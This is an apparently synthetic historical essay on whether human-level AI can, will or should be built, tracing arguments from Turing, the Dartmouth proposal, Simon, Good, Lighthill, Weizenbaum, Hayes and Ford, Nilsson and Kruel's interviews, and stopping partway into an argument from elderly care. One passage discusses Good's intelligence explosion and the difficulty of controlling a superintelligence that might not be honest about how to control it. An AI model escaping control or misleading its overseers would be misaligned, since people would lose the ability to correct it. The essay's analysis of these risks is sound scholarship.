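# Whether human-level AI will be built, and what could justify building it

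## What human-level AI means and why its founders wanted it (1947–1961)

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is a machine that can do most of what people do with their minds, by whatever method. Some researchers have aimed to build such a machine since the 1940s, when engineers were still building the first general-purpose electronic computers. The usual name today for roughly the same goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that spread after about 2002 and that several companies have since adopted for what they are trying to build. Superintelligence means a machine far better than the best people at nearly every mental task.

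None of these terms has an agreed boundary. Nilsson (2010), who had worked in the field for fifty years, defined intelligence in his history *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* as whatever enables an entity to "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". He placed "smart cameras" and many animals towards one end of a continuum and humans at the other, and saw no particularly sharp breaks in between. Deciding when a machine has reached human level therefore requires choosing a line, and people have chosen different ones.

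OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Other definitions require a machine to match people at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks, paid or not. A machine that did most paid work better than people but could not learn a new card game from a friend's explanation would meet OpenAI's definition but not the others. A machine with every human mental skill but no body could fail OpenAI's definition, because much of the economy's work may require hands. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind avoided the problem of physical work by counting only non-physical tasks. They also graded performance, so that a "competent" AGI outperforms half of skilled adults at a wide range of such tasks and a "superhuman" one outperforms all of them.

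Counting the jobs machines have replaced is also an awkward way to measure progress towards human-level AI. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online study guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of farming. Almost everyone used to farm, and machines took over most of that labour long ago, so by a crude count farm machinery might already qualify as human-level AI. Anyone who measures progress by jobs, as Nilsson proposed in his 2005 "employment test", first has to decide which jobs to count. The guide also points out that people have many skills and that machines are better at some of them than others. If "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every skill, the first machine to qualify will be much better than a person at many of them, so the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence may be small.

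### Three questions, and two kinds of reason

People who argue about human-level AI often treat three questions as one: whether anyone can build it, whether anyone will, and whether anyone should. The first is about nature and engineering, the second also depends on money, institutions and people's choices, and the third is about justification. Anyone who forecasts that such a machine will exist by some date is therefore implicitly assuming that somebody will keep paying for the work. If human-level AI can't be built, it won't be, but showing that it can be built would not answer the other two questions.

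Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work underlies the general-purpose computer, illustrated the difference in a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. He wrote that engineers could make fairly accurate electrical models of nerves, but that there was very little point in doing so. He compared it to putting a lot of work into cars that walked on legs instead of using wheels.

The third question calls for a rationale, meaning a reason that would justify building human-level AI, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motive is a reason that in fact moves a person, company or state to build it, whether or not it justifies doing so. The two can differ even within a single project. In 1946 the same laboratory took on the construction of Turing's Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE. The rationale for the machine was cheap calculation. The laboratory's director thought that one such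 computer might solve every problem the country would bring to it, and Turing expected it to do the work of about 10,000 "computers", the people who then did sums by hand. Yet Turing told the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby in a letter that he was more interested in modelling the action of the brain than in the practical uses of computing. That interest would still have been a motive for him to build the ACE even if doing the sums by hand had turned out to be cheaper.

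### Turing's hopes, 1947 to 1951

On 20 February 1947 Turing lectured on the ACE to the London Mathematical Society, in what seems to be the earliest public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Much of the lecture covered memory, circuits and programming, but near the end he predicted that the machine would in time take over the work of both its "masters", who would write its programs, and its "servants", who would feed it punched cards. Sensors and mechanical limbs would replace the servants, and programs could replace the masters in any technique that became routine. He thought the masters might resist by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish", and called this reaction "a very real danger". He was worried that they would obstruct the change, and did not consider whether their resistance might be justified.

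He then said, "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience," but did not say why we want one. He explained that we might get one by letting the machine alter its own instructions until it produced results nobody had foreseen, like a pupil who has added much to a master's teaching.

In his 1948 report, Turing considered replacing every part of a man with machinery, including cameras, microphones and wheels, and letting the machine roam the countryside to learn for itself. He rejected the plan as too slow and impracticable, and mentioned in passing that it would seriously endanger ordinary citizens. He preferred to build a "brain" more or less without a body, which might practise on games, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Some of these have obvious uses, and he thought cryptography might prove the most rewarding. But he chose among them largely by how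 little contact with the outside world each required. Here too, his criterion helps a researcher decide where to start but doesn't explain why anyone would want the finished machine.

Two years later Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one human and one machine, and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if the interrogator is wrong about as often as when both players are human. Turing thought the new question had the merit of separating intellectual capacities from physical ones. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. He estimated that about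 sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might finish the job in fifty years of steady work if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed programming something like a child's mind and educating it.

In the paper, Turing questioned whether certain features of a thinking machine were worth building, but never whether the machine itself was. He saw little point in covering it in artificial flesh, and wrote that an attempt to build one that enjoyed strawberries and cream would be "idiotic". He offered only the hope, as a reason for the machine itself, that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields".

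Turing also knew that people might not want a thinking machine. Nearly all of the nine objections he answered in 1950 deny that a machine could think. The exception, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection, is that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope that machines cannot do it. Turing thought this too insubstantial to need refuting and recommended consolation instead. That is a fair reply to someone who concludes from dread that thinking machines are impossible, since dread is no evidence about what machines can do. But it doesn't answer someone who accepts that the machine is possible and would rather nobody built it. Turing was less dismissive elsewhere. In 1948 he had called such objections purely emotional but admitted that they could not be wholly ignored. In a 1951 passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he warned that a thinking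 machine might think better than we do, "and then where should we be?" He added that even if people could switch it off at strategic moments, the species would feel greatly humbled.

That passage comes from a radio talk. Turing ended it by saying he believed that trying to make a thinking machine would help people find out how they themselves think. This is the nearest thing to a reason for building one in any of these texts.

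### Understanding the mind and getting work done

That is a scientific aim. The engineering aim is to get work done, which sets a different standard of success. A program that plays chess by methods no human uses may be excellent engineering but a poor theory of human thought. A program may also be good psychology because it makes the same mistakes as a tired student, but those mistakes would keep customers from buying it.

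McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave the field its name in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which called for a two-month study by ten men. They based the study on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The group would try to make machines use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". They thought the main obstacle was a lack of good programs, more than a lack of computing power. The proposal itself, which fills the first five pages of a seventeen-page typescript, does not explain why anyone should want machines to do these things. The remaining pages cover the four proposers' qualifications and interests.

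This was a request for money, but the proposal proper does not argue that its goal is worth pursuing. John McCarthy had approached the Rockefeller Foundation earlier that year, and the officer he met was unsure whether it would pay for such a visionary project, according to the encyclopaedia article *Dartmouth workshop*. The proposers responded with a list of seven research topics and a promise of "significant advance" on at least one problem. Perhaps they thought the benefit was too obvious to mention, or that scientists need no more reason than an open question.

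Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, did give a reason, in a 1957 talk written with his collaborator Allen Newell. The audience came from operations research, the use of mathematics to improve decisions in business and government. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts. Simon began by distinguishing well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and which a known method can feasibly solve, from ill-structured ones, which make up most of what executives decide. Some problems are ill-structured because the answer isn't a number, as when a manager drafts a sick-leave policy. Others have goals that nobody has a formula for, such as the quality of a school system. And for most practical problems, no workable algorithm exists. Operations research had therefore helped the factory manager and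 the production-scheduling clerk far more than the vice-president.

Simon's remedy was heuristic programming, giving a computer rules of thumb that usually help instead of a procedure guaranteed to succeed. He and his colleagues had already written a program that used such rules to discover proofs of mathematical theorems. He proposed using the theory behind it both to understand how people solve problems and to have computers solve them.

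Better management decisions are a real reason to build programs that help managers, but the goal was much broader. Simon went on to announce that the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied", and he offered no separate reason for wanting that. None of his four predictions for the next ten years concerned management either. A computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics took seriously, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements". IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov at chess until 1997, thirty years later than Simon had forecast.

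The programme's scientific aim was worked out more carefully than its engineering aim. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, required a theory to predict how a person would perform on a given task, identify the processes involved, and predict the incidental phenomena that accompany problem solving. This standard is demanding, but a machine can meet it on one kind of puzzle without approaching human ability in general. The aim of understanding the mind justifies building models of it, but does not obviously justify building a complete artificial mind, still less putting one to work. The engineering aim also falls short as a justification, because a collection of separate tools, each good at one job, might do the work.

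Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth proposers, raised the question of justification directly in his survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961). He imagined a visitor to Earth who had heard of marvellous mechanical brains but found only a few computers proving undistinguished theorems, playing games and sorting printed letters. He asked whether this was enough to justify so much interest, "let alone deep concern". Minsky believed it was, because the world stood at the start of an era that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence and "quite possibly" dominate. His answer gives people a reason to pay attention to this era but not to help bring it about, and a reader who feared domination by machines could accept all of it and still oppose building them. Minsky then turned to technique, including how to avoid searching all of the roughly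 10^120 paths through a game of chess.

Minsky's own motive is easier to find. He later recalled that as a student he saw only three interesting problems in science. He thought genetics might not be profound and physics was profound but solvable, while intelligence seemed "hopelessly profound", so he chose intelligence. He thanked the US Army, Navy and Air Force for supporting the work. They presumably had other motives, which are not recorded in the acknowledgement.

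### Good's last invention

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the first argument for human-level AI that did not depend on curiosity or on a particular job. Good (1962) expected work on artificial intelligence to grow exponentially for perhaps eight years, with applications multiplying towards a limit he found hard to estimate. Three years later he defined an "ultraintelligent machine", now called a superintelligence, as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.

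Vinge quoted the central passage of Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, and an ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at every such activity. It could therefore design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself, which could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

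Good's argument differs in kind from Simon's case for helping managers. Good did not need to name a use, because the machine's value would lie in the later inventions it supplied. If the argument works, it outweighs any list of particular benefits, and it explains why someone might want a general machine even when separate tools could do every known job. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) drew a stronger conclusion, that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine. The last-invention argument implies that people could stop inventing once they had the machine, but it does not show that they would perish without it. That conclusion requires a further premise, for instance that a threat is coming which unaided people cannot meet in time.

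Good's argument has two weak points. First, even if a machine can design a better machine, each improvement may be harder than the last, and if the difficulty rises faster than the machines' ability, the intelligence explosion will stall. Second, the argument requires a machine docile enough to explain how to control it, but people could safely rely on the explanation only if the machine were already honest with them, and securing that honesty is a large part of controlling it. If people could not control the first ultraintelligent machine, it might be their last invention because it left them unable to make another, which would be a reason not to build it.

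## Early objections to the goal and the replies (1973–2013)

By the early 1970s, funders of AI research had begun to question its purpose. In Britain, the Science Research Council, which funded university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI work, and researchers at Edinburgh were pressing it to buy an American computer. The council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it the next year with replies from other scientists. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces the whole exchange. Lighthill called the survey a "highly personal" view, formed over two months of reading, talking and writing to researchers.

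### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term motive. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people with machines for specific purposes such as reading handwriting, translating languages or assembling products. In Category C, research on the central nervous system, scientists built computer models of the brain or of mental processes and compared them with experiments. These categories correspond to the engineering and scientific aims that Simon and Newell had pursued in the 1950s. Lighthill thought both worth supporting, although both had achieved less than researchers had hoped.

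Category B stood for "bridge" and also for "building robots". By a robot Lighthill meant a device that mimics some human abilities without trying to replace people at anything useful. It did not need a body, so he counted chess programs and programs that stacked imaginary blocks on an imaginary table. Since these robots did no useful work, he thought their builders could justify them mainly by what they taught researchers in the other two categories. He looked for such lessons and concluded that category B was failing to provide them.

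Lighthill's main evidence was that general methods had not worked. A program that chooses among *n* options at each of *r* steps has *n*^*r* possible sequences to consider. Ten options and ten steps give ten billion sequences, and every further step multiplies the total by ten. Because of this "combinatorial explosion", a faster computer helped very little. Programs overcame this problem only when people supplied detailed knowledge of one narrow subject. The best chess programs judged positions by a formula that people had built from their own experience of the game, and they still played only like experienced amateurs. Lighthill greatly admired a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that could discuss a table of blocks in ordinary English. But it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to sustain a slow conversation, and he expected the explosion to defeat any attempt to extend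 the method to wider subjects. He concluded that a general-purpose program, "the coveted long-term goal of AI activity", was as remote as ever. He predicted that the field would break up over the next twenty-five years as its useful parts joined the industries and sciences that used them.

Much of this concerns whether anyone could build such a machine, and Lighthill's doubts about its purpose depended on the answer. He conceded that devices with general capabilities were an attractive idea. A machine that could do most human jobs would have belonged in category A, since it would replace people for practical purposes, and he thought automation was easy to defend. Category B looked pointless to him largely because general methods kept failing, so research on them produced only toys.

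For the rest of the century Lighthill was largely right about the methods. Even Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge that people supplied and on chips that IBM designed for chess. He was wrong about the longer run. He wrote that handwriting recognition appeared completely out of reach, and he doubted that anyone would produce a translation program versatile enough to sell. Ordinary phones now do both, and a single language model can translate, write programs and answer questions about chemistry. He had declined to speculate beyond the year 2000, so this does not refute his forecast, but it removes the main support for his view that research on general machines has no practical point.

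He also had an argument that does not depend on whether general methods work. He wrote that problem solving is only a small part of what makes people effective, and that someone who is clever but cannot feel or relate to others achieves little, because there is "no way of seeing which are the right problems". If he was right, people should keep choosing the problems, though they might still want a machine to solve them.

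Lighthill also speculated about why people built robots if they had so little reason to. He mentioned literature's long fascination with artificial people, from the homunculus to *Frankenstein*, and asked whether scientists were obliged to satisfy the public's fondness for robots. He then raised a theory that men work hard at creative tasks, including pure science, to make up for being unable to give birth. If so, robots would be the ideal compensation. He noted that most robots operated in something like a child's world as a man sees it, playing games, doing puzzles, building towers of bricks and recognising pictures in drawing-books. He called the theory highly uncertain and his own conclusion "perhaps quite wrong", but he tentatively described the relationship between a robot and its builder as "pseudo-maternal".

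The evidence for this theory is weak because, as Lighthill himself had explained, bricks and board games were also the easiest worlds to describe to a small computer. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the scientific value of the work. Lighthill suggested the motive when he could find no rationale for the work, but even if researchers did have that embarrassing motive, the work could still have a rationale.

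### What the researchers said their work was for

Sutherland suggested that the B should stand for "basic". He argued that basic research in AI had its own aim, to discover what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour and to state the principles behind them, whether or not any animal used those mechanisms or industry had a use for them. He also argued that building robots with cameras and hands had scientific value, because people who prepare a machine's input do part of its thinking without noticing. Until researchers gave computers raw images of real objects, nobody had realised how messy most visual information is or how much work it takes to interpret.

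Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, compared robots to wind tunnels. Aerodynamics links aircraft engineering to the study of birds, and wind tunnels are only equipment for testing it. Similarly, he wrote, robots were equipment for testing a theory of intelligence, still primitive, that would apply to both people and machines. He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers but had not asked for their opinions.

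In June 1973, John McCarthy, Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory debated with Lighthill at the Royal Institution in London. AIAI's *BBC TV* (2017) preserves the debate on film. McCarthy's notes for it, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), define AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms apart from their applications and from how people or animals realise them. He complained that Lighthill had not recognised this "even as a proposition to be refuted".

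He developed the argument in a published review of the symposium, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. How to solve a problem, he wrote, depends more on the problem than on who is solving it. Chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. If so, experiments can discover facts about chess, and about problem solving generally, that belong neither to engineering nor to the study of the brain. Experiments had shown, for instance, that which lines of play a chess program examined mattered more than its formula for judging positions. Lighthill had assumed that the program's skill lay in the formula.

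McCarthy also answered one of Lighthill's best examples. Lighthill had pointed out that conventional engineers, without AI, had built a system that landed airliners more reliably than pilots could. McCarthy agreed, but noted that the system had radio signals to follow and a straight runway already cleared for it. A machine that had to find an unprepared dirt strip, tell it from a road and avoid the cows on it would need AI. His point was that specialised methods work best where people have already simplified the surroundings. He made it only in passing, but it is one of the better practical arguments for generality in the exchange.

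He judged AI only moderately successful so far. He wrote that too many papers had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone got a computer to do a new thing and reported it without explaining how the program worked.

The other two commentators were less supportive of the field. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, sided with Lighthill. He doubted that AI had originated many of the programming ideas its defenders credited to it, and he joked that the only room between automation and psychology was for making machines do "complicated and useless things". Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh welcomed basic research but thought AI's main scientific value was in helping to explain human thought, which was close to Lighthill's own category C. So supporters of continued AI research disagreed about its purpose.

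Sutherland, Michie and McCarthy showed that category B had its own aim, a general theory of intelligence. That is a respectable aim for a science, and Lighthill gave no reason for leaving it out. In *What is science for?* (2020), the historian of science Agar writes that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Someone who believed that would tend to overlook an aim like McCarthy's. Agar also found that Michie had drawn a very similar map of the field in a mid-1960s report to the same council, with automation and brain research as the two ends of a dumbbell and a question mark on the bar between them. He concludes that Lighthill must have taken his categories, directly or indirectly, from Michie, whose work they did most to damage.

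But this aim, like the founders' wish to understand the mind, is a reason to study intelligence and not yet a reason to build a human-level machine. Engineers can learn about airflow from a wind tunnel even if no one builds the aircraft. Michie also promised economic benefits, namely less work for programmers and new applications that would help Britain compete, but better programming tools might have provided both.

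In its overview, Chilton Computing blames the report for a massive loss of confidence in AI among the British academic establishment, including the council itself, that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme did not come until September 1982, when a meeting produced proposals that became part of the Alvey Programme, a national scheme for computing research.

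It is harder to say how much of this Lighthill caused. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), drawing on Agar's research, reports that the council was concerned about the cost of what Edinburgh wanted and gave Lighthill "quite a strong steer" about what it expected him to find. The council may therefore have lost some of its confidence before he wrote his report. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that the report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", because it had allowed the university to reorganise the work and sideline Michie. Whether or not he was right, the episode shows that a funder's doubts about the purpose of AI could slow work in one country while it continued elsewhere.

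### Weizenbaum on tasks that machines should not have

Lighthill complained that building intelligent machines for their own sake was a poor use of money. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that some uses of such machines would be wrong even if the machines worked.

Ten years earlier Weizenbaum had published ELIZA, a program whose best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. Someone who typed that she was unhappy might be asked how long she had been unhappy. The program understood nothing, but people confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He was more disturbed that some psychiatrists wanted to treat patients with such programs. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who had written a similar program, and his colleagues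 suggested in 1966 that one computer system might handle several hundred patients an hour.

Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make legal decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that they might sometimes get them right. He objected to the basis on which they would make them. People learn what grief, shame and loyalty are by having bodies, growing up among other people and needing them. A machine would have a different history, so he thought any intelligence it developed would be alien to human concerns. In his view, judging a defendant or treating a patient requires someone who shares the human history, and even a correct answer from something that does not share it is unacceptable.

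He named two kinds of application that people should avoid, or at least approach with great caution. The first puts a computer in place of a person in a relationship that depends on respect, understanding or love. The second has irreversible side effects that are hard to foresee, and meets no pressing need that people could not meet in another way. His example of the second was automatic speech recognition, which he feared would make it cheap for governments to listen to telephone calls.

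The consolation Turing recommended in 1950 does not answer Weizenbaum's objection, because Weizenbaum was willing to suppose that machines could think and asked what we should let them do.

Whether Weizenbaum was right about judges and therapists depends on whether the value of their work lies in the result or in who does it. A patient with a broken tooth has no reason to care whether a person or a machine guides the drill. But an apology that a machine composes and sends on someone's behalf is worth very little, however well it is worded. Weizenbaum in effect treated judging and therapy like the apology. A defendant facing a prejudiced judge might think judging is more like dentistry, and someone who cannot afford a therapist has to compare the machine with no treatment at all. Most such jobs probably have both kinds of value, so a flat prohibition is hard to defend, but equally good results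 from a machine would not settle the matter either.

McCarthy reviewed this book too, under the title *An Unreasonable Book*. He accused Weizenbaum of moralising vehemently and vaguely, and warned that authorities could abuse such rules. Weizenbaum's two descriptions fit some cases well, but their vagueness is a real difficulty because most paid work involves a little respect and understanding, and he gave no way to tell how much should rule out a machine.

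His first kind of application also concerns the use of a machine rather than its existence. A country could build a machine able to judge criminal cases and then refuse to appoint it. The second kind concerns the machine's existence as well, since irreversible effects may follow once it exists and anyone can use it. Human-level AI fits this second kind better than speech recognition does, because it would change far more of life at once. Weizenbaum's principle would therefore require the people who want to build it to justify doing so, by showing that it meets a pressing need that people could not meet otherwise.

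### Hayes and Ford, and Nilsson's reply

In the 1990s two AI researchers, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, argued first that Turing's imitation game was a harmful measure of progress. Then, in their 1998 article *On Computational Wings*, they argued that the field should stop aiming for human-level intelligence.

They pointed out that aircraft fly without copying birds, and argued that AI need not copy people. This is sound advice about method, but it does not count against human-level AI, which can work by any method. Engineers still pursued flight after they stopped copying birds. The comparison is a stronger objection to the goal itself. Airlines do not need aircraft that can perch on a twig, and matching the full range of human abilities may likewise be a poor goal for machines.

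Hayes and Ford also noted that machines already beat people at many tasks, so human level might be too modest a goal. Machines were already better at arithmetic and were becoming better at chess. But a machine can play chess far better than any person and still be unable to clear the pieces off the table, and for tasks like that, human level was still a distant goal.

Their most memorable argument was economic. They questioned why anyone would spend a fortune to manufacture human cognition when it "is not in short supply". There are plenty of people, they wrote, and we already have "well-proven ways of making more of them".

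One answer is that people often replace a plentiful thing because the substitute is cheaper. British mill owners bought power looms even though there was no shortage of hand weavers. A country can also have plenty of people but too few who are willing and able to do one kind of work, such as caring for the old. Raising more people to do it takes about twenty years, and they may not choose that work.

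Nilsson's reply to Hayes and Ford followed the first of these lines. He wrote that there were still many human skills nobody knew how to automate, and that researchers would keep trying for two reasons. One was the prospect of employing machines instead of more expensive people, however many people there were. He thought this would sustain a "strong and irresistible urge" to build machines that could do whatever people are paid to do. The other was scientists' wish to understand the brain, which would lead them to keep building computational models of its many functions.

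Nilsson had already tied the goal to paid work in 2005, when he proposed the employment test as a replacement for Turing's game. A machine passes if it can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, has reprinted the central passage with Nilsson's sample of 22 occupations from an American job-listing service. The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal, proofreader and financial examiner, as well as dishwasher, roofer's helper, security guard, small engine repairer, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult and that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since people do all of those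 things.

The test has clear advantages over the imitation game. A machine cannot pass it by fooling someone for five minutes, and partial success counts. The test also addresses the worry that human abilities are an arbitrary checklist, because somebody already pays for every item on the list.

Its weak points are the words "fraction" and "acceptably". "Fraction" could refer to occupations or to workers. The United States employs millions of retail salespeople but only a couple of thousand geographers, so a machine that could do only the geographer's job would score one in 22 if occupations are counted and almost zero if workers are. "Acceptably" leaves open who has to accept the result. An employer might be satisfied with a machine that counsels couples when the couples are not, and Weizenbaum would have said that neither should be satisfied.

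Nilsson also had a reply to anyone who thought a collection of separate tools could do all this work. In 1996 he had challenged researchers to build a robot that would run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. People in the building would ask it to do whatever they thought it could, judging by its sensors and limbs, and its builders could not list those requests in advance. The robot would therefore have to plan, and learn tasks its programmers had not foreseen. This is a practical reason to want generality, because much ordinary work consists of tasks nobody has specified beforehand, but it does not show that one machine has to be able to do all 22 jobs.

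The reply to Hayes and Ford is strong as a prediction about motives. Employers will have a reason to want cheaper labour for as long as they pay wages, and Nilsson's argument doesn't depend on any one company or decade. The scientific motive supports the goal less strongly, because scientists can stop at models of single abilities.

However, this reply leaves open whether building human-level AI is justified. An employer who saves money by replacing a worker has a reason to do it, but the worker bears part of the cost. Nilsson expected total output to rise, but warned that people who lost their jobs would have to find others or go without, and that society would need a way to share the wealth that machines create. If society found one, cheap labour could be a good rationale for human-level AI, because people could have more of what they need for less work, but employers' desire to save money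 does nothing to bring about that sharing. Sharing the wealth would also leave other fears unresolved. Nilsson quoted the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who had warned in 1987 that dictators could use AI to rule through robot armies without needing much human cooperation, and that people might lose all reason to work or strive.

The Foresight Institute offered some reassurance about wages, based on the principle of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write ten reports or cook ten meals, while a person can write one report or cook five meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up a whole report for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a fifth of one. If they trade at half a report per meal, the person can cook for an hour and get two and a half reports instead of writing one. The machine's owner gets five meals for the quarter of an hour the machine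 spends writing those reports, instead of the half hour it would spend cooking. The institute therefore suggested building machines whose strengths differ from ours, so that trade would still benefit both sides after the machines had become better at everything.

The principle is correct, but it does not guarantee anyone a living. The machine could cook those five meals in half an hour, so its owner will never pay the person more for an hour's cooking than half an hour of machine time is worth. If machine time becomes very cheap, the person's wage will be very low too. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Nilsson also quoted, thought wages might fall too low for most people to live on, although even a small share of the new wealth might keep everyone in comfort. Whether people received that share would depend on who owned the machines and whether the owners shared the wealth.

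### What researchers told Alexander Kruel

Between 2011 and 2013 the blogger Alexander Kruel emailed AI researchers questions about the risk from AI and published the answers of those who agreed. The replies also show what people in the field thought of the goal. He chose researchers mainly for their reputation or on readers' suggestions, and many declined to answer, so the interviews show the range of opinion better than they show how common each opinion was.

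Kruel first asked by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence. He told people to assume favourable political and economic development, with no intervening war or disaster. These assumptions largely set aside whether anyone would pay for the work, so the question was mainly about how hard it was.

Pat Hayes refused to give a date. He wrote that intelligence has too many sides to be measured on one scale, as sea level is, and that machines were already superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. His answer was "never" for an accurate imitation of a human being, like HAL in the film *2001*. He thought this was probably close to impossible and would not be useful, since HAL failed in its mission by being too human and having a nervous breakdown. His main reason, which he and Ford had given in the 1990s, was that people were not scarce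 enough to justify building artificial ones at great cost. He expected a self-driving car to drive far better than any person because it would not have a person's attention span or reaction time.

This is a good argument against building imitation people, but it does not apply to the goal as Nilsson understood it. A company that wanted a driver, a paralegal and a proofreader would be glad to have systems that did those jobs without human psychological weaknesses. Driving, Hayes's own example, is a job, so it could count towards the employment test.

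Nilsson replaced Kruel's question with his own, asking when AI would do around 80 per cent of human jobs as well as people or better. He gave a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2100. He also wanted spending on the safety of such machines to start a little above its current level and grow greatly as they came closer. Kruel later dropped the phrase "human-level", which had irritated several people, and asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

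| Researcher | What the dates refer to | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | Science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| J. Storrs Hall | Same | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Pei Wang | Same | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Eray Özkural | Same | 2025 | 2030 | 2045 |
| Laurent Orseau | Same | 2017 | 2032 | 2100 |
| Kevin Korb | Same | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 |
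| Nils Nilsson | 80% of human jobs | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
| Brandon Rohrer | Roughly human-level machine intelligence | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 |

The 50 per cent dates differ by up to 180 years, even among people answering the same question. None of these researchers had to say why anyone would want human-level AI, but some of Kruel's other interviewees brought it up themselves. Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona saw little reason to think that people wanted complete, autonomous machine scientists. He expected researchers to spend another few decades building assistants and amplifiers for human scientists. Economists now call this augmentation, where a machine makes a worker better at a task, as opposed to automation, where it replaces the worker.

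Özkural expected powerful AI soon but thought that artificial persons were unnecessary. When people suggested robot bartenders and firefighters, he asked who would want a bartender that could solve problems in general relativity. He thought a very intelligent machine could be an ordinary computer that solved scientific problems on request, with no body, no personality and no say in human affairs. He quoted Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 and fifty years later wanted a machine that could find cures for cancer and AIDS, and would not be disappointed if it could not pass as a rock star.

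Özkural's distinction is useful because most of the benefits people hope for from superintelligence are answers to questions. It also weakens, or at least narrows, Good's case for the last invention, since a machine might supply the inventions without being able to do everything else people do. Keeping the machine to that role is difficult, however. One reader replied that people are too slow to check every step. A firm that lets its machine act on its own answers will often beat a firm that waits for someone to approve them, so even people who want only an adviser may have a motive to build something more independent.

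Peter Gacs, a computer scientist at Boston University, thought this was already happening. In his view, people build machines to enhance and complement human abilities rather than to compete with them directly, and machines become better than people at some tasks as a side effect. He expected these side effects to add up until machines had taken over more and more of the work that people proudly call creative, though he thought jokes about stupid machines would not go out of date for at least eighty years. People would avoid admitting defeat by deciding each time that the task had not been worthy of a human being. They would also keep handing a few decisions to machines each day because it gave them an advantage. If Gacs was right, machines could come to do most human work without anyone choosing that goal, and a good argument against the goal would do little to prevent this.

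## The argument from care of the elderly (1983–2018)

Gacs did not say which kind of work would push engineers towards a fully general machine. Looking after old people at home is one candidate. The argument for it has four steps:

1. As populations age, there will be too few people to look after those who are frail.
2. Care at home involves so many different and unpredictable tasks that only a machine of roughly human generality could do it.
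3. Families and governments already pay for care, and would pay for such a machine.
4. A need that has nothing to do with AI research could therefore supply the rationale for human-level AI that the researchers themselves mostly left out.

If this argument works, it answers Hayes and Ford, because carers could be scarce even if human cognition in general is not. It would also satisfy Weizenbaum's condition that a technology with irreversible effects must meet a pressing need that people could not meet in another way.

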